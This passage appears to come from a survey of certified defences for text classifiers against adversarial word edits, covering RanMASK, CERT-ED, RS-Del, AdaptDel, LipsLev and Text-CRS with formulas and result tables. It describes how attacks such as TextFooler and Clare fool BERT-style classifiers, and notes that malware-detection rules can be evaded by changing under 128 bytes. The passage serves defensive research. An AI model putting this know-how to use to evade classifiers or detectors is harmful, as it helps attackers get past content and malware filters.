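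Texts of similar length can therefore have very different radii. In the 2024 rerun, film reviews from IMDB and emails from a spam collection both averaged about 230 words. At a masking rate of 90%, the median radius was two words for the reviews and six for the emails, with accuracies of 86.9% and 97.7%. Spam emails, like news items, usually contain many words that indicate their category.

Masking removes sentiment words, but the placeholders it leaves behind may also lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues masked 95% of the words in IMDB reviews, accuracy fell to 50%, although a typical review still had about 11 visible words. When they deleted 95% of the words instead, accuracy was 85.6%. Both methods remove the same share of sentiment words, so at this rate the placeholders seem to cause much of the drop. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many placeholders may confuse the base classifier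 on long texts.

### Surviving an attack without a certified radius

The masking rate that gives the largest radius is not always the one that appears most robust under attack. Zeng and colleagues ran the synonym attack TextFooler against BERT-based versions of RanMASK on AG News. They combined the predictions for the masked copies either by counting votes, as the certificate requires, or by averaging the base classifier's numerical outputs.

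| Masking rate | Accuracy under attack, votes | Accuracy under attack, averaged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 51.9% | 47.3% |

When the masked copies are combined by voting, hiding 5% of the words looks like the better defence, even though its certified radius is close to zero. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the way TextFooler searches, which is to change one word at a time and measure how the scores change. With so few words hidden, nearly all copies receive the same label, so a single change hardly moves the vote and the attack has nothing to guide it. Averaging the copies' outputs instead reveals the small changes, and most of the apparent robustness disappears. An attack that changed several words at once could also get around the problem. Zeng and colleagues recommend hiding about 90% of the words for AG News, whether the copies are combined by voting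 or averaging.

The attack tests on SST2 used a masking rate of 30% because it preserves accuracy. With random masking at this rate, the classifier kept 12.9% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 5.4% for an unprotected RoBERTa. Accuracy rose to 23.4% when a language model helped choose which words to hide, favouring those that looked out of place and so were more likely to be the attacker's. Neither version has a useful guarantee. At 30%, a replaced word is visible too often for the bound to certify even one replacement in a typical sentence. The formula for Δ also assumes that every mask is equally likely, which is no longer true when a language model helps choose the words.

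## Counting insertions and deletions as well: edit distance

A certificate that counts only substitutions, such as RanMASK's, stops applying if an attacker inserts even one word, because every later word shifts by one position. Huang and colleagues illustrate *CERT-ED* with an email from the Spam-assassin collection. Clare, a published attack that can insert words as well as replace them, fooled an undefended classifier by adding two words. The smoothed classifier in *CERT-ED* labels the email as spam with a certified radius of three in edit distance, so the guarantee covers this attack.

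*CERT-ED* adapts a method that mostly the same researchers had developed for malware a year earlier in *RS-Del*. Both methods alter the input only by deleting words (or bytes, for malware). Each word is deleted independently with the same fixed probability, called the deletion rate, so the number of remaining words varies from copy to copy. The base classifier reads the remaining words in order, with no gaps between them.

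### How deletion alone covers all three edits

At a deletion rate of 90%, an inserted word disappears from 90% of the copies, and those copies look just like copies of the original text. Masking would leave a placeholder for the inserted word, so the copies would still be longer than copies of the original.

For attacks that mix several kinds of edit, the proof uses the longest common subsequence of the original and attacked texts. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. For example, if an attacker changes "Click here to claim your prize" in a long email to "Click right here to collect your prize", the longest common subsequence is the original email without "claim", which is the same as the attacked email without "right" and "collect".

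Random deletion removes "claim" from 90% of the original email's copies and removes both "right" and "collect" from 81% of the attacked email's copies. In both groups, the remaining text is a random selection of the words the two emails share, so the base classifier gives each label in the same proportions.

If the original scores 95% for "spam" and 5% for "not spam", the worst case works out as follows:

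- The 10% of the original's copies that contain "claim" may all count towards "spam". The copies without "claim" then contribute at least 85 percentage points to its score.
- The matching group is smaller for the attacked email, 81% of copies instead of 90%, so its contribution shrinks to 76.5 points.
- Even if the base classifier answers "not spam" for every copy with "right" or "collect" in it, "spam" wins by 76.5% to 23.5%.

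The true worst case may be milder than this. Certificates for images usually find it exactly with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, but Huang and colleagues explain in *RS-Del* that this is intractable for edit distance. They instead use a valid bound that may overstate the worst case.

### Five edits, six or 21

A replaced word does the most damage, because it leaves one unshared word in each text. If the attacker replaces r words and the deletion rate is p, all r disappear from a share pʳ of the copies. No score can then move by more than 1 − pʳ, and the label is safe if the gap between the top two scores is more than twice that. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

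r = ⌊log_p((2 + s₂ − s₁) / 2)⌋

Here s₁ is the top score, s₂ is the runner-up's score, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the email, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.55. Since 0.55 lies between 0.9⁵ (0.59) and 0.9⁶ (0.53), the radius is five.

The radius would also be five if the attacker could only replace words, so the certificate covers insertions and deletions at no extra cost. Ruling out replacements makes the radius larger. Huang and colleagues derive a formula for each combination of permitted edits, and the same scores give these results:

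| How the other text may differ from the certified text | Fraction inside the logarithm | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced, with or without additions and removals | (2 + s₂ − s₁) / 2 = 0.55 | 5 |
| Words added or removed, none replaced | 1 / (1 − s₂ + s₁) = 0.526 | 6 |
| Words added only | 1 / (1 − s₂ + s₁) = 0.526 | 6 |
| Words removed only | 1 + s₂ − s₁ = 0.10 | 21 |

Additions are dangerous because the new words can influence every copy in which they appear. If six words are added, 53.1% of the copies contain none of them, and 95% of those copies still count as "spam", so the guaranteed score is 50.5%. A seventh word would lower it to 45.4%.

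The copies of a shortened email are the copies of the original that happen to lack the removed words. If 21 words are removed, these are 10.9% of the original's copies. At worst, they include all the copies labelled "not spam", which make up 5% of the original's copies. The other 5.9 points are labelled "spam", so "spam" still has 54% of the shortened email's copies.

A radius of six without replacements is not stronger in every respect than a radius of five with them, because an attacker who can only add and remove words needs two edits to replace one. Six edits therefore cover at most three replaced words. The guarantees all follow from the same scores and all apply to the email, which keeps its label after any five edits, after six additions or after 21 removals.

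The table in *CERT-ED* counts the edits that turn the other text into the certified one. Huang and colleagues treat the certified text as the one the classifier receives, possibly after an attack, and the other text as the unknown original. If an attacker inserted words to produce the received text, removing those words recovers the original, so the table's entry for insertions is the one that gives 21. The entry for deletions gives six.

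Their reading suits a spam filter, which receives only the final email. If an email scores 95% for "not spam", its sender cannot have produced it by adding 21 or fewer words to an email that the filter would have caught. An evaluation on clean test emails instead measures what an attacker could do to them next. Padding a clean email with extra words then counts as an addition, and the radius is six. Anyone who looks up "insertion" in the published table and applies the 21 to a clean email overstates its protection more than threefold.

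When all three kinds of edit are allowed, the direction in which edits are counted makes no difference, because deleting a word reverses an insertion. *RS-Del* uses both directions: it describes an attacker who starts from the original file, but its table of radii counts edits towards the certified one. This doesn't affect its experiments, because they allow either all three kinds of edit or only substitutions. *AdaptDel* counts edits from the certified text, so "insertion" there means adding a word to that text.

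### Median radii on five collections

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED with RoBERTa as the base classifier on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB), spam (Spam-assassin), unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews). Each cell below gives the median certified radius for any mix of edits, followed by the accuracy on unattacked texts. The last row, calculated from the formula, gives the largest radius any text can reach at that deletion rate.

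| Collection (average words) | Accuracy without smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 94.8% | 2 (93.3%) | 3 (91.7%) | 3 (87.8%) | 0 (25.1%) |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 1 (89.6%) | 2 (88.3%) | 3 (85.6%) | 6 (68.0%) |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 98.0% | 3 (97.8%) | 6 (97.8%) | 10 (97.8%) | 25 (84.2%) |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 3 (98.9%) | 6 (98.3%) | 10 (96.1%) | 19 (86.9%) |
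| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 2 (95.6%) | 5 (93.2%) | 8 (92.1%) | 16 (85.8%) |
| Largest possible radius | – | 3 | 6 | 13 | 68 |

Huang and colleagues report their main results at a deletion rate of 80% for AG News, 95% for SatNews, and 90% for IMDB, Spam-assassin and LUN. The median certified radius is two words for AG News and IMDB, six for Spam-assassin and LUN, and eight for SatNews. These were the best results for word-level edit distance in 2024. *AdaptDel* has since improved on them by adjusting the deletion rate to the length of the text.

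Some of these medians reflect the deletion rate more than the classifier. At a 90% deletion rate, at least half of the spam emails reach a radius of six, the highest possible at that rate. Raising the rate to 95% lifts the median to ten with no loss of accuracy, so a radius of six had understated the classifier's robustness. At a 50% rate, the median is zero for all five collections, because a radius of one would require a gap of 100 points between the top two scores, which no finite sample can establish.

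When 99% of words are deleted, IMDB reviews could in principle be certified for up to 68 edits, but the median certified radius is six and accuracy falls to 68%. A typical review keeps only two or three words at that rate, often not the ones that carry its sentiment. In AG News, about two-thirds of the copies contain no words at the same rate, and accuracy drops to the level of random guessing among the four topics.

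Certification is also faster with deletion than with masking, because the base classifier reads much shorter texts. At a deletion or masking rate of 90%, certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

### What counts as one edit

The formula for the radius doesn't specify a unit, so the radius is measured in whatever pieces the tokenizer splits the text into before the certifier deletes some of them. In the CERT-ED experiments, the tokenizer splits the text at spaces, so the radius counts space-separated words, even though RoBERTa later reads smaller tokens.

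Four changes to the twelve-word review about the slow film show how much the number of edits depends on the unit used to count them. The last column ignores capitalization, as one of the certificates below does.

| Change | Edits in words split at spaces | Edits in characters, ignoring capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "The film" becomes "The whole film" | 1 | 6 |
| "wonderful" becomes "won derful" | 2 | 1 |
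| "truly wonderful" becomes "trulywonderful" | 2 | 1 |
| "The film" becomes "THE FILM" | 2 | 0 |

Whether words or characters are the stricter unit depends on the attack. A radius of one word covers an added word of any length, which a radius of one character does not. Only the one-character radius covers a single stray space inside a word.

Huang and colleagues note that CERT-ED can also certify edits in characters if the tokenizer splits the text into characters. The random deletion would then have to remove individual characters. At a deletion rate of 90%, the 26 characters of "The film was slow at first" would shrink to two or three, which give a classifier very little information. All the radii reported in *CERT-ED* are in words.

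Malware detectors can use a much smaller unit because program files are long. The detector in *RS-Del* reads a file as a sequence of bytes, and one edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one byte. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file of a million bytes keeps about 5,000. Huang and colleagues report a median certified radius of 137 bytes at this rate, and an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing.

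They then repeated the experiment with each edit changing a whole instruction instead of a single byte. A disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions, grouped the bytes. The median radius was again 137, one short of the maximum for that deletion rate, which is 138 in any unit. Because an instruction can consist of several bytes, the second guarantee covers larger changes to the file even though the number is the same.

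A radius of 137 bytes is enough against some attacks on malware detectors and far too small against others. Two attacks that alter only a file's header made medians of 17 and 58 byte edits. Three others made between about 17,000 and two million.

A defender can also make the radius larger for one label than for another. Attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious, so robustness matters more for malicious files. Huang and colleagues therefore had the smoothed classifier label a file malicious when that label's score exceeded 5%, instead of 50%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones, a difference that a single median for the whole test set would have hidden. They kept false alarms at 0.5% by making the base classifier less likely to label a file malicious, and the share of missed malware hardly changed.

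### Edit distance without random copies

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies a classifier directly, without smoothing it. Its method, LipsLev, calculates the most that one edit can change the classifier's output, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. If the top label leads by 2.7 and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, two edits can't change the label. Like interval bounds, the calculation needs no sampling, and the classifier processes the text only once.

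Here, each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. *LipsLev*, a set of conference slides (Abad Rocamora, 2025), gives the example of changing "Elections in Spain" to "Elec!tions in SpaiT", which takes one insertion and one substitution. The classifiers lowercase text before reading it, so changing a letter's case doesn't count as an edit. The guarantee covers only characters that occur in the collection.

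LipsLev works for convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the text. In these experiments the window spans five or ten characters, so an edit affects only the few windows around it. The network then adds up the windows' results without regard to their position, so the shift that an inserted character causes in the rest of the text doesn't affect the total. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a limit for each layer and multiply these to get a limit for the whole network. During training, they divide each layer's output by its limit, so that one edit can change the lead by at most 1.

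They trained three versions of the classifier for each collection, which differ in how they measure the size of a vector. These are the results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at two characters:

| Collection | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 1 character | Certified at 2 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST2 | 69.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 69.6% | 28.7% | 6.8% |
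| Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The median radius is zero for every collection except Fake-News, where the figures come from only 50 articles. The radii are low partly because the bound is conservative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested the AG News classifier on every text one character away from each original, up to 85,686 texts for one news item. The classifier labeled all of these texts correctly for 62.1% of the items, but LipsLev could prove this for only 38.8%. The exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per item, and LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. At two characters, the exhaustive check was too slow to finish.

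The training that makes the proof possible also lowers accuracy. On SST2, networks of the same design reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training, but LipsLev could not certify any sentences for them.

LipsLev cannot yet certify models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models are transformers, for which no finite limit on the change in output holds across all inputs. Most also merge characters into larger tokens before processing a text, so a method like LipsLev would first need a limit on how much one edited character can change those tokens.

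## The radius as a share of the text's length

Editing two words changes 10% of a 20-word sentence but only 0.5% of a 400-word review. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report the certified rate, a text's certified radius divided by its word count. For RanMASK, the median certified rate on AG News was 11.4% at a masking rate of 90%. On SST2, it was 8% at a masking rate of 70% and 10% at 80%, the two settings with a median radius of two words. If the radii are one word too high, as they probably are, the rates for the same texts would be about 9% on AG News and 4% to 5% on SST2.

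The median rate and the median radius can come from different texts. On SST2 at a masking rate of 60%, the median radius is one word, but the median rate is 7.41%, or two words out of 27. The rate also changes in large steps when texts are short. One word of a 19-word sentence is 5.26%, which is the median rate on SST2 at masking rates of 20%, 30% and 40%.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues report radii but no rates. Dividing the median radius by the average length gives a rough substitute, here for a deletion rate of 90%:

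| Collection | Average words | Median radius | Share of the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 6 | 2.6% |
| LUN | 270 | 6 | 2.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 5 | 1.3% |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 0.9% |

Spam messages and IMDB reviews are almost equally long, so the spam radius is three times the IMDB radius in either unit. The spam radius is twice the AG News radius in words, but only a third of it as a share of the text's length. Part of this reversal comes from the deletion rate, which limits how large a radius can be, and not from the classifiers.

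### A ceiling that does not depend on length

At a deletion rate of p, the share of copies that contain none of r replaced words is pʳ. A certified radius of r words is possible only if this share is at least one half, even when the base classifier gives every copy of a text the same label. The largest possible radius is therefore three words at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. At 80%, for example, three replaced words leave 51.2% of the copies unaffected, but four leave only 41.0%.

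This calculation does not use the length of the text. At a deletion rate of 90%, the method can certify a radius of at most six words, which is 16% of a 38-word news item, 2.6% of a 228-word spam message and 0.6% of a 1,000-word article.

In long texts, masking has nearly the same limit as deletion. At a masking rate of 90%, a 228-word message has 23 visible words. Six replaced words are all hidden in 52.4% of the copies and seven in 47.0%, so the limit is again six. It is three at a masking rate of 80% and 13 at 95%, as with deletion. RanMASK's shortcut for β doesn't change these limits, because β is 1 when every copy gets the same label. In very short texts, masking has a lower limit than deletion. For example, if one word of a ten-word text stays visible, the limit is four words instead of six.

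The malware experiments in *RS-Del* illustrate how closely a median can follow the ceiling. Huang and colleagues report the median radius both in bytes and as a share of the file:

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Median share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 0.0023% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 0.0052% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 0.0093% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 0.0262% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 0.0555% |
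| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 0.2269% |

On a second collection of files, the medians at 97% and 99% were again 22 and 68 bytes, although the detector was less accurate there. The shares were about half as large, as one would expect if the files were about twice as long.

The spam medians of three and six words in *CERT-ED* also equal their ceilings, and only the median of ten, at a rate of 95%, is below its ceiling. The three medians are 1.3%, 2.6% and 4.4% of the average message's length, so the 2.6% share reflects the chosen rate just as much as the six-word radius does. The IMDB median of two words at 90% is well below the ceiling of six, so the scores limit the radius there, not the ceiling.

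Huang and colleagues also split the test sets into four groups by length and report how many texts the median certified region contains. The corresponding radii at a deletion rate of 90% follow from these counts:

| Length group | IMDB: average words | IMDB: radius | IMDB: share | Spam: average words | Spam: radius | Spam: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92 | 2 | 2.2% | 74 | 5 | 6.7% |
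| Second | 147 | 2 | 1.4% | 172 | 6 | 3.5% |
| Third | 216 | 2 | 0.9% | 282 | 6 | 2.1% |
| Longest | 461 | 3 | 0.7% | 396 | 6 | 1.5% |

With a fixed deletion rate, the radius hardly grows with length, so the share falls.

### Deleting more of longer texts

AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts. In their slides, they compare a six-word headline, "Money Funds Fell in Latest Week", with a 23-word item about interest rates in South Africa. They count one key phrase in the headline and three in the item. A low deletion rate would certify too little for the item, but a rate of 90% would leave about 53% of the headline's copies with no words. They therefore use a rate of 60% for the headline and 90% for the item, which leaves between two and three words of each on average.

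For a text of L words, the rule is

deletion rate = max(minimum rate, 1 − k / L)

where k is the average number of words left once the text is long enough for the second term to apply. With k = 20, the ceiling grows almost in proportion to the length:

| Words in the text | Largest radius at a fixed 90% | Share | Deletion rate with k = 20 | Largest radius | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 90% | about 6 | 3.0% |
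| 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 95% | about 13 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 98% | about 34 | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 99% | about 68 | 3.4% |

The share levels off because, at high deletion rates, the ceiling is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Since 1 − p equals k / L, the largest certifiable share is about 0.69 / k. Certifying 10% of a long text would therefore require a classifier that can classify the text from about seven words.

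The minimum deletion rate is needed for short texts. With k = 20 and no minimum, a 30-word text would lose only a third of its words, and no radius above zero is possible at a rate below 50%. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues set the minimum to 90% and k to about a tenth of the collection's average length. The deletion rate therefore rises above 90% only for texts longer than average. Among shorter texts, the radius as a share of length still falls as length increases.

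The ceilings for k = 20 are approximate because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length, which changes the deletion rate. The rate is 95% for a text of 400 words and 95.01% for a neighbour of 401. If the rate were fixed, the two texts' probabilities of producing a given set of remaining words would differ only by a constant factor. With two rates, the factor depends on how many words remain. The longer text's higher rate makes copies with many words left slightly rarer relative to copies with few.

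Huang and colleagues correct for this by assuming the worst case, in which the leading label's votes that the edits cannot affect come from the copies that lose the most probability in the neighbouring text. This gives a lower bound on the label's score there, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound for the runner-up. Both bounds depend only on the lengths of the two texts and the number of words they share, so the program does not need to examine each neighbour. For a radius of 13, it checks 105 combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions. It raises the radius until a combination fails, and the search takes less than 5% of the running time.

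The printed algorithm returns the radius that failed, the same mistake as in RanMASK's algorithm. But the accompanying text gives the right rule, and the results follow it. With the minimum rate set to 50%, the median IMDB review had a radius of zero, which could not happen if the radius were counted one too high.

In a variant called AdaptDel+, Huang and colleagues choose k separately for each range of lengths. They try different values on training texts and keep the one that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy is at least 75% (40% for Yelp, a collection of customer reviews with five possible labels). This took 8 to 12 hours per collection on one graphics processor. The table gives the mean certified radius, with accuracy on unattacked texts in brackets. Misclassified texts count as a radius of zero.

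| Collection (average words) | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134) | 69.3% | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 98.0% | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

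Compared with the fixed rate, AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14% to 32% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius on spam and LUN, but much of that gain probably comes from deleting more words. The fixed-rate classifier in this comparison could not certify a radius above six words, whereas at a fixed deletion rate of 95% the median radius was already ten words on both collections. Ordinary AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% reached a mean radius of 11.58 on spam and 9.64 on LUN, with accuracies of 97.7% and 96.2%. Means and medians are not directly comparable, but the advantage of AdaptDel+ over a well-chosen fixed rate looks much smaller than the difference in the table.

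Huang and colleagues test whether the radii follow length by rescaling the distributions of radii and text lengths and measuring the difference between them, which is zero if they have the same shape. Moving from the fixed rate to AdaptDel reduced the difference from 0.42 to 0.20 on IMDB and from 0.57 to 0.30 on spam, but raised it slightly on Yelp, from 0.26 to 0.28. This is weak evidence, because the two distributions can have the same shape even if the large radii belong to the short texts. The results by length group are more convincing. On Yelp and IMDB, the clear gains in certified accuracy were in the longest quarter of texts, and results for shorter texts were mixed. On LUN, AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods in the shortest quarter, which Huang and colleagues attribute to an unstable search for k.

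### When to use a share and when to use a count

A share of the text's length is a better unit than a word count for long documents with evidence spread throughout. If one word in ten marks a message as spam, an attacker has to replace twice as many words in a message twice as long to remove the same proportion of the evidence. *CERT-ED* gives the example of fake news, which a classifier usually recognizes from features of the whole article. At a deletion rate of 99%, the median radius for unreliable news was 19 words, or 7% of the average article, although the classifier received only about three words at a time.

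Expressing the radius as a share also makes sense if longer texts give attackers more opportunities. Zeng and colleagues think this is probably why BERT-ATTACK changed the label of every IMDB review that an unprotected classifier had labelled correctly, but only 71.8% of the AG News items. If so, a fixed number of certified words protects a long text less than a short one. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because in their results the same attack succeeded on 93.4% of SST2 sentences, which are shorter than AG News items but, like IMDB reviews, express sentiment.

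When the verdict depends on one word, a count is more informative than a percentage. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which a radius of one would force into the same label. The decisive word is a third of the sentence. In an otherwise neutral 300-word review, it would be 0.3% of the text, but replacing it would still reverse the meaning. A radius of one would be too large in both cases, even though the percentages are very different. The IMDB results by length fit this pattern. The median radius stays at two or three words while the average length grows from 92 to 461 words, and the ceiling of six is too high to explain this.

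Malware detection is a similar case. Many security companies use YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns defined by rules. Huang and colleagues ran a published set of rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore evade most of these rules by changing fewer than 128 bytes, however long the file is. Readers can compare a certified radius of 137 bytes directly with that number, but they would need the file's length to compare a certified rate of 0.06%.

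## Distances between word embeddings instead of words

Replacing "film" with "movie" counts as one edited word, and so does replacing it with "carpet". In embedding space, "movie" is close to "film" and "carpet" is far away, so a distance measured there can give slight changes in meaning less weight than drastic ones, although antonyms can also be close together. Embeddings also let researchers reuse the Gaussian noise and the radius formula that Cohen and colleagues developed for images. The resulting radius is hard to translate back into text, because an attacker can only type real words.

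Text-CRS applies this idea to more kinds of attack than any other method. Zhang and colleagues represent a text by its words' embeddings and, separately, by the words' positions. They certify four kinds of attack, each with its own random alteration and its own radius:

| Attack | Random alteration | What the radius adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swaps words for synonyms, close ones more often | Ranks of the synonyms used |
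| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Places moved by all words |
| Insertion | Shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings | Euclidean distance between embeddings, with a separate limit on places moved |
| Deletion | Shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words | Number of deleted words, with a separate limit on places moved |

Each alteration needs its own training, so these are four different smoothed classifiers. If one has a deletion radius of 2 and another has a reordering radius of 100, neither is thereby certified against both attacks. When the type of attack is unknown, Zhang and colleagues suggest the insertion version, since all four attacks amount to moving words, changing their embeddings, or both.

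### Summed synonym ranks

The synonym radius is based on a list of each word's synonyms, ranked from closest to most distant. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "good" with its closest synonym, "excellent", counts as 1, and replacing it with the more distant "admirable" counts as 4. These ranks are added up across all replaced words. Zhang and colleagues explain that a radius of 200 for a 50-word text lets every word change to any of its four closest synonyms, because 50 × 4 = 200. The same radius would also let ten words change to their twentieth-closest synonyms, so it does not correspond to any particular number of edited words.

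If s₁ is the top score and s₂ the runner-up's, the radius is the larger of two expressions:

(1/2ε) · ln(s₁/s₂) and −(1/ε) · ln(1 − s₁ + s₂)

Here ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms per word. For scores of 95% and 5%, the second expression is larger. The last column below shows the largest radius that can be established with 100,000 random copies at 99.9% confidence, as in the main experiments.

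| Synonyms per word | ε | Radius at 95% and 5% | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 23 | 89 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 46 | 178 |
| 250 | 0.02 | 115 | 444 |

With the same scores, the radius grows fivefold only because the list is five times as long. It remains the same share of the list, and in every row an attacker who changes a single word can use the closest 46% of its synonyms. The radius of 200 in the paper's example is possible only with the longest list and requires a score of about 99.1%.

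A longer list covers more distant synonyms, but the defence must then draw from them too, which makes high scores harder to reach. On IMDB with BERT, lengthening the list from 50 to 250 synonyms lowered accuracy on unattacked texts from 91.5% to 88.7%.

The proof also makes a questionable assumption. It places a word's synonyms along a line, with "good" at 0 and "excellent" at 1, and assumes that the random draws for "excellent" are the draws for "good" shifted by one step. In use, the defence receives only the altered text, so it draws from the synonyms of "excellent", ranked by their closeness to "excellent". These may be different words in a different order. SAFER accounts for this by measuring how much the two words' perturbation sets overlap. The formula in Text-CRS has no such term, so its guarantee depends on the two synonym lists matching after the shift, which real lists may not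 do.

### How many words fit inside a Euclidean radius

For insertions, Text-CRS uses Cohen and colleagues' formula for images, so the radius is proportional to the noise strength σ. Zhang and colleagues tested it on BERT and on an LSTM, an older and smaller type of network that reads a text word by word. The LSTM uses GloVe vectors, and BERT has its own embeddings. Scores of 95% and 5% give these radii:

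| Noise level | LSTM: σ | LSTM: radius | BERT: σ | BERT: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 2.47 |

BERT's radii are five times as large, but this does not mean BERT is five times as robust, because the two sets of embeddings have different scales. Multiplying every embedding and σ by ten would multiply the radius by ten without protecting any more texts.

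To show what the radius means in practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. For the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 reaches about 7% of words' three closest neighbours. This averages 0.21 neighbours per word, so at least about 79% of words have no other word within that radius. For BERT, a radius of 2 reaches about 53% of the five closest neighbours and 11% of the 50 closest, or about 5.5 of those 50 on average. By comparison, a radius of one word in RanMASK covers every possible replacement of a word.

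Even these figures describe replacements better than insertions. Because texts have a fixed length, an inserted word displaces the word or padding in the last position, and the certificate measures the distance between the two. If "whole" is added to the twelve-word review about the slow film and the classifier has only twelve positions, "wonderful" drops out, and the radius must cover the distance from "whole" to "wonderful", which are not close. If there are free positions, "whole" displaces padding, which has an embedding of all zeros, so the distance is the length of the vector for "whole".

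The distances from several insertions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each inserted word is 1.5 away from what it displaces, the total distance is 1.5 for one insertion and about 2.12 for two. A radius of 2 therefore covers one such insertion but not two.

More noise would enlarge the radius, but it also distorts the embeddings. At σ = 1.5, BERT initially stayed at 50% accuracy on IMDB, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 84% by starting from a model they had already trained with weaker noise.

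### Which deletions the certificate covers

Insertions and deletions also move other words, and Text-CRS limits the total number of places moved to λ(s₁ − s₂). For example, swapping "was" and "truly" moves two words by one place each, for a total of 2. λ depends on how widely the defence shuffles the words. For insertions and deletions, the defence shuffles the whole text and the theorem sets λ to n, the number of positions in the classifier, so the limit can never exceed n.

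In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues object that this is too small for a deletion certificate. If an attacker deletes the first of n words, the other n − 1 words each move forward one place and the emptied slot moves n − 1 places to the end. The total is 2(n − 1), which exceeds n when n is greater than 2. The total for deleting the first r words is 2r(n − r), as long as r is at most half of n. An edit-distance certificate has to cover a deletion anywhere in the text, so Huang and colleagues conclude that Text-CRS has a radius of zero for texts of more than two words, and they left it out of their experiments for this reason.

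Even when the certified radius is zero edits, the certificate can still cover some deletions. Deleting the word at position j counts as a distance of 2(n − j), because only the words after it shift position. This distance is below n only if the word is in the second half of the text. The table applies this to the twelve-word review, with twelve positions and scores of 95% and 5%. It also includes a stricter limit, because the paper's list of noise settings implies that λ is n/2 instead of n.

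| Deleted word | Position | Places moved | Within the limit if λ = n (10.8) | Within the limit if λ = n/2 (5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 22 | No | No |
| "slow" | 4 | 16 | No | No |
| "first" | 6 | 12 | No | No |
| "but" | 7 | 10 | Yes | No |
| "ending" | 9 | 6 | Yes | No |
| "truly" | 11 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A deletion must also satisfy a condition on the number of deleted words. At ordinary text lengths, the printed formula requires the top score to be at least C(n, r) times the runner-up's, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r words out of n. One deletion from 12 positions requires a ratio of 12, so scores of 95% and 5% are enough, but 80% and 15% are not. With 43 positions, one deletion requires scores of about 97.7% and 2.3%, and two deletions require a ratio of 903, or scores of about 99.9% and 0.1%.

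The objection about positions depends on the text filling every position, so it is weaker for short texts. Padding is interchangeable, so the emptied slot only has to move to just after the last real word. If the classifier has 48 positions, deleting "The" from the review still counts as 22 toward the limit, but scores of 98% and 2% raise that limit to 46. The certificate then covers the deletion of any one word in the review.

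If the defence shuffles the words completely, their original order has no effect on the random copies. In the appendix of Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues use this fact to show that the guarantees for positions and embeddings can be combined. It also implies that moving words does not weaken the guarantee, so the deletion certificate could drop its position limit and rely on the word count alone. Huang and colleagues' calculation is correct for the published certificate, but a complete shuffle would support a better one.

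Such a classifier has to give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label. Ignoring word order did little harm in the experiments. BERT trained on fully shuffled IMDB reviews reached 91.99% accuracy on unattacked texts, compared with 91.52% for ordinary BERT.

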